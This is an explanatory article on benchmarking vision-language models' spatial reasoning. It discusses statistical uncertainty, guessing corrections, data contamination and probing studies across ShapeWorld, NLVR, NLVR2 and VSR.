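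The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For a score of 97%, it gives an upper limit of 100.3%. Wilson's method avoids this by including only the true accuracies that would make the observed score unsurprising. The table uses it for the two GPT models.

| Task | GPT-4V: score | GPT-4V: interval | GPT-4o: score | GPT-4o: interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, two objects | 77 | 68–84 | 97 | 92–99 |
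| Spatial, several objects | 60 | 50–69 | 82 | 73–88 |
| Superlative | 61 | 51–70 | 92 | 85–96 |
| NLVR | 63 | 53–72 | 81 | 72–87 |

GPT-4V's accuracy on scenes with several objects could be anywhere from near chance to more than two thirds. Its 63% on NLVR isn't clearly better than always answering "true", which scores 56% on the full public test.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V scored 57% on comparing the lengths of two lines in a preliminary experiment and 64% on the same task in the main one, with 100 items each time. The difference has a standard error of about seven points, so the choice of items alone could account for it.

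Comparing two models on the same items is easier than judging either one alone. Only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. On NLVR, GPT-4o got 18 more items right than GPT-4V. GPT-4o made 19 errors, so there can be at most 19 items that only GPT-4V got right, against 37 that only GPT-4o got right. Even in this case, the least favourable to GPT-4o, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time if the models were equally good. The same calculation gives stronger results for the three ShapeWorld tasks.

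For a score near 50%, a margin of error of three points requires about 1,070 items, and a margin of one point requires about 9,600. ShapeWorld can easily generate that many, so the main limit is the cost of running the model.

### Can 35% be chance?

LLaVA-1.5-7b scored 35% on superlatives, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A guesser would score 35 or lower on 100 items about once in 570 attempts, and would land at least that far from 50, in either direction, about once in 280. The table has 12 scores for the three LLaVA models, and the chance that guessing would produce at least one score this extreme among them is about 4%, so luck is a possible explanation but not a good one.

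Always giving the same answer doesn't explain the score either, if the items came from a balanced set. The number of true statements in a random sample of 100 varies like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, so a model that always answered "yes" would be just as unlikely to get only 35 right as one that guessed at random.

An imbalance between true and false statements would explain this. Suppose about 65% of the superlative statements were false, the smaller LLaVA always answered "yes", and the larger one mostly answered "no". The smaller model would then score about 35% and the larger a little under 65%, close to their actual scores of 35% and 61%. Wang and colleagues noticed in preliminary experiments that LLaVA tended to give the same answer whatever the image. If this is what happened, GPT-4V's 61% on superlatives was no better than always answering "no", and 50% is the wrong baseline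 for the whole column.

The smaller model may also have failed to answer some items in the required format. If it gave no valid answer to 30 items and guessed on the other 70, it would score about 35%. Counting the right answers in the released items would test the first explanation, and reading the model's replies would test the second.

### Correcting for guessing

A score of 60% sounds like a model that can do more than half the items. With two possible answers, it can mean much less. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is then

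a = k + (1 − k)/2,

which gives

k = 2a − 1.

By this formula, GPT-4o answered 94% of the two-object items and 64% of the items with several objects without guessing. For GPT-4V, the figures were 54% of the two-object items and 20% of those with several objects. The correction doubles both a score's distance from chance and its uncertainty, so the interval for GPT-4V's 20% runs from about 0% to 38%.

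The formula fails when the model doesn't guess evenly or the answers aren't balanced. Always answering "true" scores 56% on NLVR, and the formula would credit this strategy with knowing 12% of the items. If g is the accuracy that the model's fallback strategy would reach, the general version is

k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

With g at 56%, GPT-4V's estimated share of known NLVR items drops from 26% to 16%.

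Models can also be wrong without guessing. If a model judges every picture confidently but confuses left and right on a tenth of the items, it scores 90%. Under the formula, that score means it knows the answer to 80% of the items and guesses on the other 20%. LLaVA's score of 35% gives −30%, which is meaningless because a share of items can't be negative.

Shortcuts cause the most serious error, because the formula corrects only for random guessing. A shortcut that usually works raises the corrected score just as knowledge does. In the earlier example, the model that only checks whether objects are present scored 80%, so the formula gives an estimate of 60% known answers, even though the model never compared two positions.

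### Why 5,934 NLVR examples aren't 5,934 trials

The standard error formula applies only to independent items. NLVR's items are not independent, because the 5,934 public test examples from Suhr and colleagues are reorderings of 989 judged pairs, which share 266 sentences.

The table shows the 95% margin for a score of 66%, depending on what one treats as an independent trial.

| Unit | Number | Margin |
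|---|---|---|
| Example | 5,934 | ±1.2 points |
| Judged pair | 989 | ±3.0 points |
| Sentence | 266 | ±5.7 points |

The first row would be correct only if reordering the boxes gave as much information as a new image. The last row would be correct if a model always got all of a sentence's examples right or all of them wrong. Real systems fall between these cases, because a model that misinterprets a sentence still gets about half of that sentence's images right.

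A better method is to calculate the share of correct answers for each of the 266 sentences and use the variation among those shares. If their standard deviation is s, the standard error of the overall score is approximately s/√266. For the imaginary system from the discussion of consistency, which understands 32% of the sentences and guesses on the rest, s is about 0.31 and the margin is ±3.7 points if its answers don't depend on the order of the boxes. Its score of 66% therefore has an interval of 62% to 70%, whereas treating every example as independent would give 65% to 67%.

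This also makes the small size of Wang and colleagues' sample look like less of a problem. If they drew their 100 NLVR items from the public test, the sample would contain about 83 different sentences. The full test has 59 times as many examples as the sample, but only about three times as many different sentences.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, the grid-copying study, has the same problem as NLVR. It used fifteen grids of 225 cells each, or 3,375 cells in total, but a model that loses its place in one row can get many neighbouring cells wrong. On the emptiest grid, where 10.7% of the cells were filled, a model could get 89% right by calling every cell empty. The study's evidence comes more from the same gap appearing in all three model families than from the number of cells.

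### Prompts and missing answers

Scores depend on the prompt as well as the model. Wang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step on ShapeWorld and NLVR, and asking for only "yes" or "no" may give a different result. More elaborate prompts don't always raise scores. When Rahmanzadehgervi gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two worked examples of the two-circle task, both did worse than with the plain prompt. Detailed general instructions on how to approach the problem didn't help either.

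Trying several prompts and keeping the best result biases a score upward, because the highest of several noisy scores is on average too high. The Qwen team's comparison on one mathematics test favors the competing models in this way, since the team ran them with and without a particular answer format and reported the higher score, but used one fixed prompt for its own model.

Researchers also have to decide how to score a refusal or an answer the scoring program can't read. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) describes tests that excluded such answers. If a model answers 90 of 100 items and gets 81 right, excluding the other ten gives 90%, counting them as wrong gives 81%, and crediting half of them, as if the model had guessed, gives 86%. If models tend to refuse the hard items, excluding refusals inflates their scores.

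Wang and colleagues probably counted unreadable answers as wrong. One system they tested, ViperGPT, uses GPT-4 to write code that calls separate vision models. It scored 2% on the task about geometric rules, where the only answers were "yes" and "no". If ViperGPT had really answered 98% of the items wrongly, it could have scored 98% by reversing its answers. It is much more likely that its code usually failed to return an answer. The low score still matters to anyone who wants to use the system, but it isn't evidence about how well the system recognizes shapes.

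### Test items in the training data

A model may have been trained on the test items. Suhr and colleagues planned from the start to publish the answers to NLVR's public test with the items, and the 2024 task files are in a public folder on Hugging Face, mikewang's *VDLM-raw*. The version of GPT-4V that Wang and colleagues tested dates from November 2023, so it can't have been trained on that folder, but it could have been trained on NLVR, which had been online for six years by then.

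GPT-4o got 19 of 100 NLVR items wrong, so it evidently hadn't memorised all the answers. Partial exposure to the dataset during training is harder to rule out. A model that saw the sentences with their labels could learn, for example, that NLVR's writers usually meant "at least one" by "one", which would raise its score without improving its vision. Models trained after 2024 may also have seen the exact ShapeWorld items in the benchmark.

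One check is to use minimal pairs, in which a change to the picture reverses the right answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses this approach with famous visual illusions to test whether 15 models changed their answers when the image no longer matched what they had learned about the illusion. An experimenter making such pairs for NLVR would have to add or remove objects, because reordering the boxes doesn't change the answer.

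A simpler check is to generate fresh items with ShapeWorld, Kuhnle and Copestake's program, using the same settings as the published items, and compare a model's scores on the two sets. With 1,000 items in each set and accuracy near 90%, a drop of more than about three points on the fresh items would be unlikely to come from chance. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has only 100 items per task, and its settings are unpublished, so an experimenter would first have to work them out from the released images.

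## When a vision-language model errs, does it see wrongly or reason wrongly?

Suppose a model judges "A red circle is to the left of a green square" to be false when it is true. The model may have taken the circle for an ellipse, misjudged its position, or seen everything correctly and then confused left with right. All three errors produce the same wrong answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Some errors don't lower accuracy at all, because a model that misperceives the scene still has a fair chance of being right when there are only two possible answers.

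Replacing the picture with a text description of its shapes helps to separate errors of seeing from errors of reasoning. A person can check the description against the picture, and if the description is right but the answer is wrong, the fault lies in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues built such a system, the Visually Descriptive Language Model (VDLM), and tested it on the same nine tasks as the image-based models.

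### From a picture to a list of shapes

VDLM processes a picture in three steps:

1. An ordinary program traces the picture and rewrites it as vector graphics, a text format that records the outline of each patch of colour as a path. VDLM drops any path that hardly changes the picture. This removes specks, but can also remove very small shapes.
2. A small language model, Mistral-7b, translates each remaining path into a description of a shape.
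3. GPT-4 receives the list of descriptions and the statement, but not the picture, and gives the answer.

The second step is needed because GPT-4 reasoned poorly about raw paths. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7b for this step on 160,000 pairs of paths and descriptions, which they generated from random shapes. None of the pairs came from ShapeWorld or NLVR, so both tests were new to the system.

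The table shows one description, which VDLM writes as a short line of code.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | circle |
| Centre | 252 pixels from the left, 315 from the top |
| Radius | 202 pixels |
| Colour | red 175, green 155, blue 98 |
| Style | filled |

GPT-4 still has to match the three colour values to a word such as "yellow" and compare the shapes' coordinates to decide which is further left.

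The descriptions allow only nine types of object, including circles, ellipses, rectangles, triangles and polygons. These cover seven of ShapeWorld's eight shapes, since pentagons and crosses are polygons, but not the semicircle. GPT-4 can sometimes compensate for a missing type. In one maze, Mistral-7b described a star as two triangles, and GPT-4 inferred that they were the star marking the exit.

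### Did descriptions help?

The table compares GPT-4, which was given only the descriptions, with GPT-4V, which was given only the picture. The scores are percent correct on 100 items per task.

| Task | GPT-4V, picture | GPT-4, descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, two objects | 77 | 78 |
| Spatial, several objects | 60 | 63 |
| Superlative | 61 | 80 |
| NLVR | 63 | 68 |

Only the difference on superlatives is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A gap of five items or fewer can't be, because even if all five favoured the same system, a split that one-sided would occur by chance 6% of the time. The 19-item gap on superlatives would occur by chance at most about 2% of the time.

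GPT-4V is a close relative of GPT-4, so its low score on superlatives was probably due more to vision than to reasoning. GPT-4 could find the leftmost circle much more reliably when it had coordinates to compare. But it still got 37% of the statements about several objects wrong, and the score doesn't show whether the errors came from the descriptions or the reasoning. Replacing the descriptions with ShapeWorld's own list of objects would remove that uncertainty, because the list contains no errors of perception.

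Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the picture and the descriptions together. The last column of the table shows how often chance alone would produce a change at least as large, in either direction.

| Task | Picture only | Picture and descriptions | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR | 81 | 86 | 6–49% |
| Spatial, two objects | 97 | 91 | 3–15% |
| Superlative | 92 | 82 | 0.2–8% |

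The probabilities are ranges because they depend on how many answers changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the scores. On superlatives, for example, the descriptions may have made ten right answers wrong and corrected none of GPT-4o's eight errors, or made 18 wrong and corrected all eight. The drop is significant unless the descriptions corrected at least six errors. The drop on two-object scenes is significant only if they corrected none of GPT-4o's three errors there, and the gain on NLVR can't be significant whatever the split.

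Wang and colleagues blamed the lower ShapeWorld scores on faulty descriptions. Mistral-7b had no type for semicircles and tended to call them ellipses, which are also a ShapeWorld shape. If a scene has a semicircle to the left of its ellipses, GPT-4o may then mistake it for "the leftmost ellipse". With eight equally common shapes, about half of all five-object scenes would contain a semicircle, so this error could plausibly lower the score by ten points. VDLM can describe all of NLVR's shapes, and the descriptions did not appear to lower scores there. An experimenter could test the explanation by checking whether the descriptions still lower GPT-4o's score on ShapeWorld scenes without semicircles.

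### Signs of poor perception

Wang and colleagues sorted ten of the text-only system's errors on each task by hand. Faulty descriptions were the main problem on most tasks, but reasoning errors were more common on mazes. The reasoning errors also included miscounting the objects inside a box, and many NLVR sentences require this kind of counting. Ten errors are too few for a precise split. If seven of the ten came from perception, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

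The researchers also redrew each picture from its description and measured how closely the result resembled the original. Accuracy was higher when the resemblance was closer. Better descriptions probably explain some of this, but complicated pictures may also be harder to reason about.

This evidence concerns VDLM, which perceives images quite differently from an ordinary vision-language model. To study an ordinary model, Wang and colleagues used LLaVA, whose image encoder is CLIP. They trained linear classifiers to judge angles and line lengths from LLaVA's image features, both before and after the connection converted them for the language model. The encoder's features were already poor for comparing lengths, and the converted ones were worse.

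Even after the whole of LLaVA was trained on 10,000 examples of each task, it scored 50% on both angles and lengths, the same as guessing. LLaVA's language model, trained on vector graphics instead of images, scored 70% on angles and 99% on lengths. The language model could therefore learn to compare lengths if it received them in a usable form.

One of these early experiments asked models to list the objects in ShapeWorld scenes with their positions. After training on images, LLaVA gave positions that were off by 0.67 on average. Its language model, trained on vector graphics, was off by 0.07, and GPT-4V, with no training on the task, was off by 0.27. If these distances are fractions of the image's size, like ShapeWorld's coordinates, LLaVA did worse than random guessing, since two random points are about 0.52 apart on average.

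### The opposite result from photographs

Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, concluded that models could locate objects well enough and that reasoning was the bottleneck. Their benchmark, RocketScience, consists of pairs of new photographs whose captions differ only in how the objects are arranged, such as "A chair to the left of a table" and "A table to the left of a chair". A model gets credit for a pair only if it chooses the right caption for each photograph and the right photograph for each caption.

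| Model | Answer only (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 83 |
| o4-mini | | 89 |

People scored 95%. GPT-4o and Llama 4 reasoned only when prompted to, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini always reason before they answer.

Hoehing and colleagues said the models that answered directly performed at chance, which they put at 17%. But a model that guesses on four separate two-way choices gets all four right one time in 16, or 6%, so GPT-4o did better than guessing. A model can also score near zero because it favors one option, even if it can perceive spatial relations. The first option was always right for two of the questions and the second for the other two, so a model that always picks the first option scores 0%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0%, but the result doesn't show whether this was why.

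To test perception separately, the researchers asked GPT-4o and o4-mini to draw a box around each object in the photographs used for left-right questions. GPT-4o put the two boxes in the correct order 91–96% of the time, depending on which object the prompt mentioned first, and o4-mini did so 96–97% of the time. But on the benchmark's questions about these photographs, GPT-4o completed only 8% of the sets when it answered directly and 44% when it reasoned first, while o4-mini completed 97%.

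Errors in locating the objects can't explain GPT-4o's low scores. If it had reasoned perfectly from its own boxes, it would have got both photographs right in about 87% of sets. But asking for boxes also makes a model write down the positions, which is itself a reasoning step. GPT-4o may not work out the positions at all when it has to answer immediately. In that case, it failed to get information from the image, rather than reasoning wrongly from positions it already had.

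### Images, models or methods?

Different models can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because both studies tested GPT-4o, in versions released three months apart.

The images probably matter more. The boxes in the RocketScience test only had to be in the right order, which a model can achieve with a rough idea of where a chair and a table are. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on fine detail, such as whether two lines have the same length. ShapeWorld falls in between. Its shapes are well separated, but a model may have to distinguish a semicircle from an ellipse before it can use their positions.

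The prompts differed too. Wang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, which should have prevented some reasoning errors and left a larger share of perceptual ones. The gap between GPT-4o's 97% on two-object scenes and its 19% on RocketScience therefore reflects different prompts as well as different pictures. When Hoehing and colleagues also let GPT-4o reason, its score rose by 32 points.

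The two conclusions are compatible. GPT-4o could have enough visual information to judge coarse relations but need written steps to use it. It could also lack the information for fine comparisons, in which case reasoning would not help. A direct test would be to have one model judge the same ShapeWorld scenes with and without writing out its steps, and also report the objects' shapes and coordinates.

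### Is the position there but unused?

Researchers can examine the internal features of open models with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's features. An intervention changes the features to see whether the answer changes.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, used drawings much like ShapeWorld's, with three coloured squares or other shapes in a row or column. A typical question asked for the colour of the square to the left of another. Their probes could read each object's place in the row almost perfectly from the features the language model received. Strips of background above and below each object contained the same information.

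The model's answer depended on the whole strips. When the researchers swapped only the features of the left and right squares with those from another picture, the answer usually stayed the same. When they swapped the whole strips, the model gave the colour of the square on the opposite side. The language model could also partly work out the order by itself. When the researchers removed the encoder's order information, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing.

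The researchers then tried strengthening the position signal on photographs by adding the probes' directions to every visual token. This corrected 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40% of Gemma-3-4b's, while random directions of the same kind corrected only 13% and 10%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the signal's strength separately for each item, but a gain remained when they chose it on other data. So in many of these failures, the encoder evidently supplied the position, but too weakly for the language model to use it.

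A model can also use an object's position without being able to draw a box around it. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the visual tokens covering one object with an uninformative average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success at drawing a box around that object fell from 85% to 20%, but its accuracy on the relation between the two objects fell only from 96% to 95%. Widening the replaced area by one token lowered relation accuracy to 90%. The strips that Cui, Prakash and colleagues found probably explain this, since replacing only the object's tokens leaves the position information in its surroundings intact.

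Liu and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to use position information it had encoded. Probes could read positions from the model's middle layers, yet its answers about relations were right only 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four options.

Other studies disagree about how much position information the encoder passes on:

- Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, found that probes could read a token's exact position in the encoder's early layers but mostly not in its last ones. The language model then recovered it, partly from strong signals at the image's four corners.
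- Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, blamed CLIP-style encoders, and reported better spatial reasoning with other encoders and with position codes that preserve rows and columns.
- *Beyond Semantics* (2025) places the problem in the language model, where visual tokens have such large values that they drown out the position code.
- *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) reports that an encoder's features match a picture's caption equally well wherever the picture appears on a white background. This is evidence that the encoder recognises content in any position, but not that it records the position.

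Some of the disagreement arises because the probes had different tasks. Reading a token's exact row and column is much harder than telling which of three squares is in the middle. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also studied different models (LLaVA and InternVL3.5) from Cui, Prakash and colleagues (Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral models).

A successful probe doesn't prove that a model sees something and fails to act on it. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) could read the right answer to questions about "above" and "below" from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's features 94% of the time, although the model was right only 59% of the time. But the model still scored 60% when they replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, and it mostly answered "above" whatever the picture showed.

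Liao and colleagues concluded that the probe had detected this preference rather than information from the photograph. But a probe couldn't identify the right answer from a constant preference, so the questions probably contained cues too. For instance, a lamp is more likely to be above a table than below it. Randomly placed shapes provide no such cues, so probe results on drawings like those of Cui, Prakash and colleagues are easier to trust. For left and right, the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 49% without the photograph, so it was clearly using the image for those questions.

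### Which colour belongs to which shape?

A model can detect every colour and shape in a picture and still misjudge a statement about it if it doesn't register which colour belongs to which shape, a step researchers call binding. Such a model can't tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle.

Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that vision-language models track which features belong to the same object by using an internal code for each object's position in the picture. The code doesn't depend on what the object is.

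Cui, Prakash and colleagues observed this happening in two stages, with the model first locating the square and then retrieving its colour. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B two pictures of squares in different colours, each with its own question, and copied the model's internal state at the last word from one run into the other. Copying any of the first 20 layers had no effect. Copying one of the next three made the model give the colour at the position the other question asked about, but in the original picture. Copying a later layer made it give the colour from the other picture.

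A model that uses position to match colours to objects can recognise every colour correctly and still name the wrong one because it selected the wrong position. Such an error is hard to classify as a failure of either seeing or reasoning.

The same can happen with the two objects in a spatial statement. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the code that tells the encoder which column each patch is in, without changing the pixels. The three main models then answered 84–93% of questions about left and right as they did when the photograph itself was mirrored. Part of this effect was disruption, since other rearrangements of the code also changed many answers. But random rearrangements changed answers more often, by 19 to 31 percentage points, when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they preserved it.

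In most of their remaining errors, the models gave the same answer when asked where the first object was relative to the second and where the second was relative to the first, as if each object could be to the left of the other. Cui, Yang and colleagues suggested that a model might be failing to locate the objects, to use the reference object, or to bind each object to its role in the relation. A model would make the same error in ShapeWorld if it accepted both "A pentagon is to the left of a red circle" and "A red circle is to the left of a pentagon" for a scene with one of each.

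## Do results on drawn shapes carry over to photographs?

In 2019, Suhr and colleagues tested three networks on NLVR2, their second corpus, which poses the same task as NLVR but with photographs. The networks had scored between 58% and 69% on NLVR's drawings but did little better than chance on the photographs. In NLVR2, a model sees two photographs and a sentence, such as "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction," and has to say whether the sentence is true of the pair.

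### How NLVR2 differs from NLVR

Suhr and colleagues started with 124 kinds of animal and object, such as gorillas and acorns, that often appear in groups or busy scenes. They searched for photographs using phrases such as "two acorns" and used a search engine's tool to find similar ones. Paid workers removed poor images and picked out the interesting ones, which went into sets of eight. The researchers split each set at random into four pairs. A writer then chose two pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of both and false of the other two.

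As in NLVR, nearly every sentence is therefore true of some images and false of others. But nobody can rearrange the objects in a photograph as NLVR's program rearranged the shapes, so if only the two chosen pairs contained a certain object, a writer could simply mention it. Suhr and colleagues used written guidelines and bonuses to discourage this.

A worker then judged each example without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped the 8.5% where the worker's answer differed from the intended one. They collected four more judgements for each development and test example and removed the disputed examples. This left 107,292 examples, with 29,680 different sentences and 127,502 photographs. People's accuracy averaged about 96% on the final development and test sets, compared with 93% before the disputed examples were removed.

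NLVR2's sentences use 7,457 different words, compared with 262 in NLVR. Exact numbers appear in 41% of them, down from 66% in NLVR. Spatial relations are also less common (49%, down from 66%), but universal statements are more common (17%, up from 7.5%).

The table compares accuracy on the two public test sets, in percent. The researchers trained each system separately for each corpus.

| System | NLVR | NLVR2 |
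|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 56.2 | 51.1 |
| MAC | 57.6 | 51.4 |
| FiLM | 62.2 | 52.1 |
| N2NMN | 69.1 | 51.1 |
| Feature-based classifier | 67.7 | 54.8 |

The feature-based classifier was the most accurate model on NLVR2, but it lost most of the advantage over always answering "true" that it had on NLVR. It had an exact list of the objects on NLVR, but on NLVR2 it had to use counts from an object detector, which makes mistakes. Some neural networks memorized the training examples without learning the task. For example, a plain image-and-text network reached 94% accuracy on the training data but 52% on the public test.

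### NLVR or NLVR2?

Some papers call NLVR2 by the older test's name. *Bridging Hidden States in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, has a section headed "Natural Language Visual Reasoning", but its scores are for NLVR2. If a paper doesn't describe the images, readers can usually tell which test it used from the number of examples.

| | NLVR | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | one drawing with three boxes | two photographs |
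| Training examples | 74,460 | 86,373 |
| Development examples | 5,940 | 6,982 |
| Public test examples | 5,934 | 6,967 |

*A Surprising Failure?* (2024), which tested GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, reports a test set of 5,940 examples, so it must have used the drawings. A score above 70% for a specially trained model almost certainly refers to the photographs, because no system trained on NLVR seems to have passed 70% working from the pixels.

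### Can the photographs give away the answer?

NLVR2's design prevents a model from getting far with the sentence alone, but it gives less protection against cues in the photographs. Suhr and Artzi (2019) looked for such cues in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*. Most sets of photographs went through the writing task twice, so many pairs appeared with two sentences. If writers chose pairs at random, the two labels would match half the time. In the training data, they matched for 62.8% of the 33,866 pairs that appeared twice. For the 345 pairs that appeared three times, all three labels matched in 37% of cases, against an expected 25%.

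Suhr and Artzi thought the likely reason was that writers prefer to describe two pairs that resemble each other, so different writers tend to choose the same ones. A model that could predict these choices would get some answers right without reading the sentence.

To find the worst case, they calculated the score of an imaginary model that knows the commoner label of every pair in the development set. Of the 6,982 examples there, 2,300 belong to pairs that appear once as true and once as false, so the model gets half of those right. It gets all the others right, for a score of

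(4,682 + 1,150) ÷ 6,982 = 83.5%.

This figure greatly overstates the danger because the hypothetical model is given the answers. It is therefore right about all 1,120 examples whose pair appears only once, even if the writer chose at random.

The rate of agreement gives a more realistic limit. Let p be the probability that a writer makes a given pair true. Two writers working independently then give the pair the same label with probability

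p² + (1 − p)².

If all pairs lean equally strongly one way or the other, p must be about 75% or 25% for this to equal 62.8%. A model that could always tell which way a pair leans would score about 75%, or less if some pairs lean more strongly than others. A real model may not reach even that score, because a writer's preference depends on the other pairs in the set, which the model doesn't see. The image-only network that Suhr and colleagues trained scored 52%.

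As a remedy, Suhr and Artzi released balanced subsets of the development and test data, which contain only image pairs that appear once with each label. Any rule that ignores the sentence scores exactly 50% on these. They tested LXMERT, a model that Tan and Bansal had pretrained on images and text before training it on NLVR2. Its accuracy was 74.5% on the full public test and 73.1% on the balanced part. On the unreleased test, it did slightly better on the balanced part than on the whole. *Reasoning over Vision and Language* (2021) reports the same check on later models, which also showed no undesirable reliance on the images alone.

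### What small edits reveal

LXMERT's score was much less robust to small changes in the test items. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, took examples from ten datasets and altered each slightly, usually so that the right answer changed. For NLVR2, they changed a quantifier ("at least one" to "exactly one"), a number, an object (dogs to cats) or a property (yellow to green), or they replaced one of the photographs with a similar one. If a sentence said there were more dogs on the left, for instance, they could replace the right-hand photograph with one that had an equal number of dogs.

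LXMERT's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original test to 61.1% on the roughly 1,000 edited examples. Corrected for guessing, its accuracy fell from 53% to 22%. It got an original and all its edited versions right in 30.1% of the 479 sets. A set has about two edited versions on average, so a model with these accuracies would get about 28% of sets fully right even if its answers within a set were unrelated. Getting one version right evidently made LXMERT little more likely to get the others right.

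Two other explanations could account for part of the drop. The edited examples may be harder for people too, but Gardner and colleagues checked human accuracy on only four of their ten datasets, and NLVR2 was not one of them. A tendency to answer "true" would also lower the score on the edited examples if most sets are like the NLVR2 example they printed, in which the original statement is true and every edited version is false. Separate scores for true and false items would show how much this tendency matters.

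### Does NLVR2 still separate models?

The highest recent score appears to be 93.7%, from *PaliGemma 2* (2024). That paper describes a family of Google models that researchers train further for each task. The table combines its results with scores for general-purpose models from *Weaving Context Across Images* (2025), which lists GPT-4V and GPT-4o as a single entry.

| Model | NLVR2 (%) |
|---|---|
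| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 58.9 |
| GPT-4V/GPT-4o | 88.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 89.4 |
| PaliGemma 2, 3 billion parameters | 90.9 |
| PaliGemma 2, 10 billion | 93.3 |
| PaliGemma 2, 28 billion | 93.7 |

The PaliGemma 2 scores come from a "minival" set, so they may differ a little from scores on the official test. *PaliGemma* (2024), the report on the earlier version, describes minival as a small set held out from the training data.

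NLVR2 still distinguishes weak models from strong ones, but the strongest have little room left to improve. People score 96%, and the best model is less than three points behind. On the public test, a score of 93% has a margin of error between 0.6 points (treating all 6,967 examples as independent) and 1.1 points (treating only the 1,995 sentences as independent). A gap as small as the one between the two larger PaliGemma 2 models is therefore little evidence that one is better.

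Developers of leading models now tend to report results on other tests. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses BLINK and MuirBench to compare models on tasks with several images. The GPT entry above scored only 68% on MuirBench, so that test had more room for improvement. Recent papers use NLVR2 mainly as a convenient measure for smaller experiments. *Collaborative Multi-Mode Pruning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how much accuracy a model loses when researchers remove parts of the model. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) uses it with LXMERT to study the effect of training data.

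In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 got 49% of the counting questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58%. A score near 90% on NLVR2 therefore doesn't mean that models have mastered reasoning across several images.

### What drawings leave out

The shapes in ShapeWorld, such as circles, have no front, so one cannot face another or face away from it. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) raise this as one of their main objections to tests on drawn scenes. Their dataset, VSR, has 10,972 examples, each pairing a photograph with a short caption, and covers 66 spatial relations.

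The researchers collected captions by showing a worker two photographs that each contained, for example, one cat and one laptop. The worker completed the sentence "The cat is ... the laptop" by choosing a relation from a list that made the caption true of one photograph and false of the other. The task is again statement verification, and each caption contains a single relation.

People scored 95.4% on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), while LXMERT and a similar model called ViLT scored about 70% after training on it. The models did worst on relations that involve orientation, such as "facing" and "parallel to", where they were close to chance. They didn't seem to do better on relations that had more training examples.

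Orientation also affects ordinary words like "left". In one photograph, a potted plant is to the left of a bench as the viewer sees it, but the caption "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench" is true for someone sitting on the bench. Linguists call the system of directions a speaker uses a frame of reference, which is relative if it depends on the viewer and intrinsic if it depends on the object. Liu and colleagues told their workers to count a caption as true if it was true in either frame. ShapeWorld's rule compares distances from the left edge of the picture, so it would mark this caption false.

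Depth and distance are also more complicated in photographs. In ShapeWorld, "in front of" means that one flat shape covers part of another. In one VSR photograph, a cow is behind a car but visible only in the car's side mirror. What counts as "near" depends on the objects, since a person near an oven is usually much closer to it than a person near a train. When Liu and colleagues tested models on kinds of object missing from the training data, accuracy on relations such as "near" fell from almost 75% to about chance.

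These differences show that a perfect ShapeWorld score would leave much of spatial language untested. But they may not explain most of the models' errors on VSR, and for left and right there is evidence that they don't. Of 616 true captions about left and right, 84% were true only from the viewer's position, 11% only from the object's own position, and 5% from both. A model that compared positions in the picture would therefore get about 89% of the true captions right, and nearly all of the false ones, because those are false from both positions. ViLT, trained on left-right captions alone, scored 54%. It was failing mainly at the simple kind of left and right that ShapeWorld tests, although the small number of training examples may be part of the reason.

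Later models do better on VSR. In a comparison from 2025, GPT-4o scored 79% and Qwen2-VL-7B 82%.

### What photographs mix together

The argument for drawings is that a wrong answer about them has fewer possible causes. In one NLVR2 example, the model must judge whether the left photograph has twice as many dogs as the right one and at least two dogs are standing. A model that gets this wrong may have missed a dog behind a sofa, mistaken sitting for standing, miscounted, misunderstood "twice" or ignored half of the sentence. Liu and colleagues also criticised NLVR2 for this, and acknowledged that generated scenes give the experimenter full control. VSR is a compromise because its captions are simple but its pictures are uncontrolled.

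Photographs also show familiar things, so a model can sometimes answer from memorised knowledge instead of the picture. For example, a model that has learned that dogs have four legs can answer "four" without counting. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) presents a benchmark of neutrally worded counting questions that test whether memorised knowledge overrides what the picture shows. This error is much less likely with drawn shapes, because there is no usual number of blue triangles in a box.

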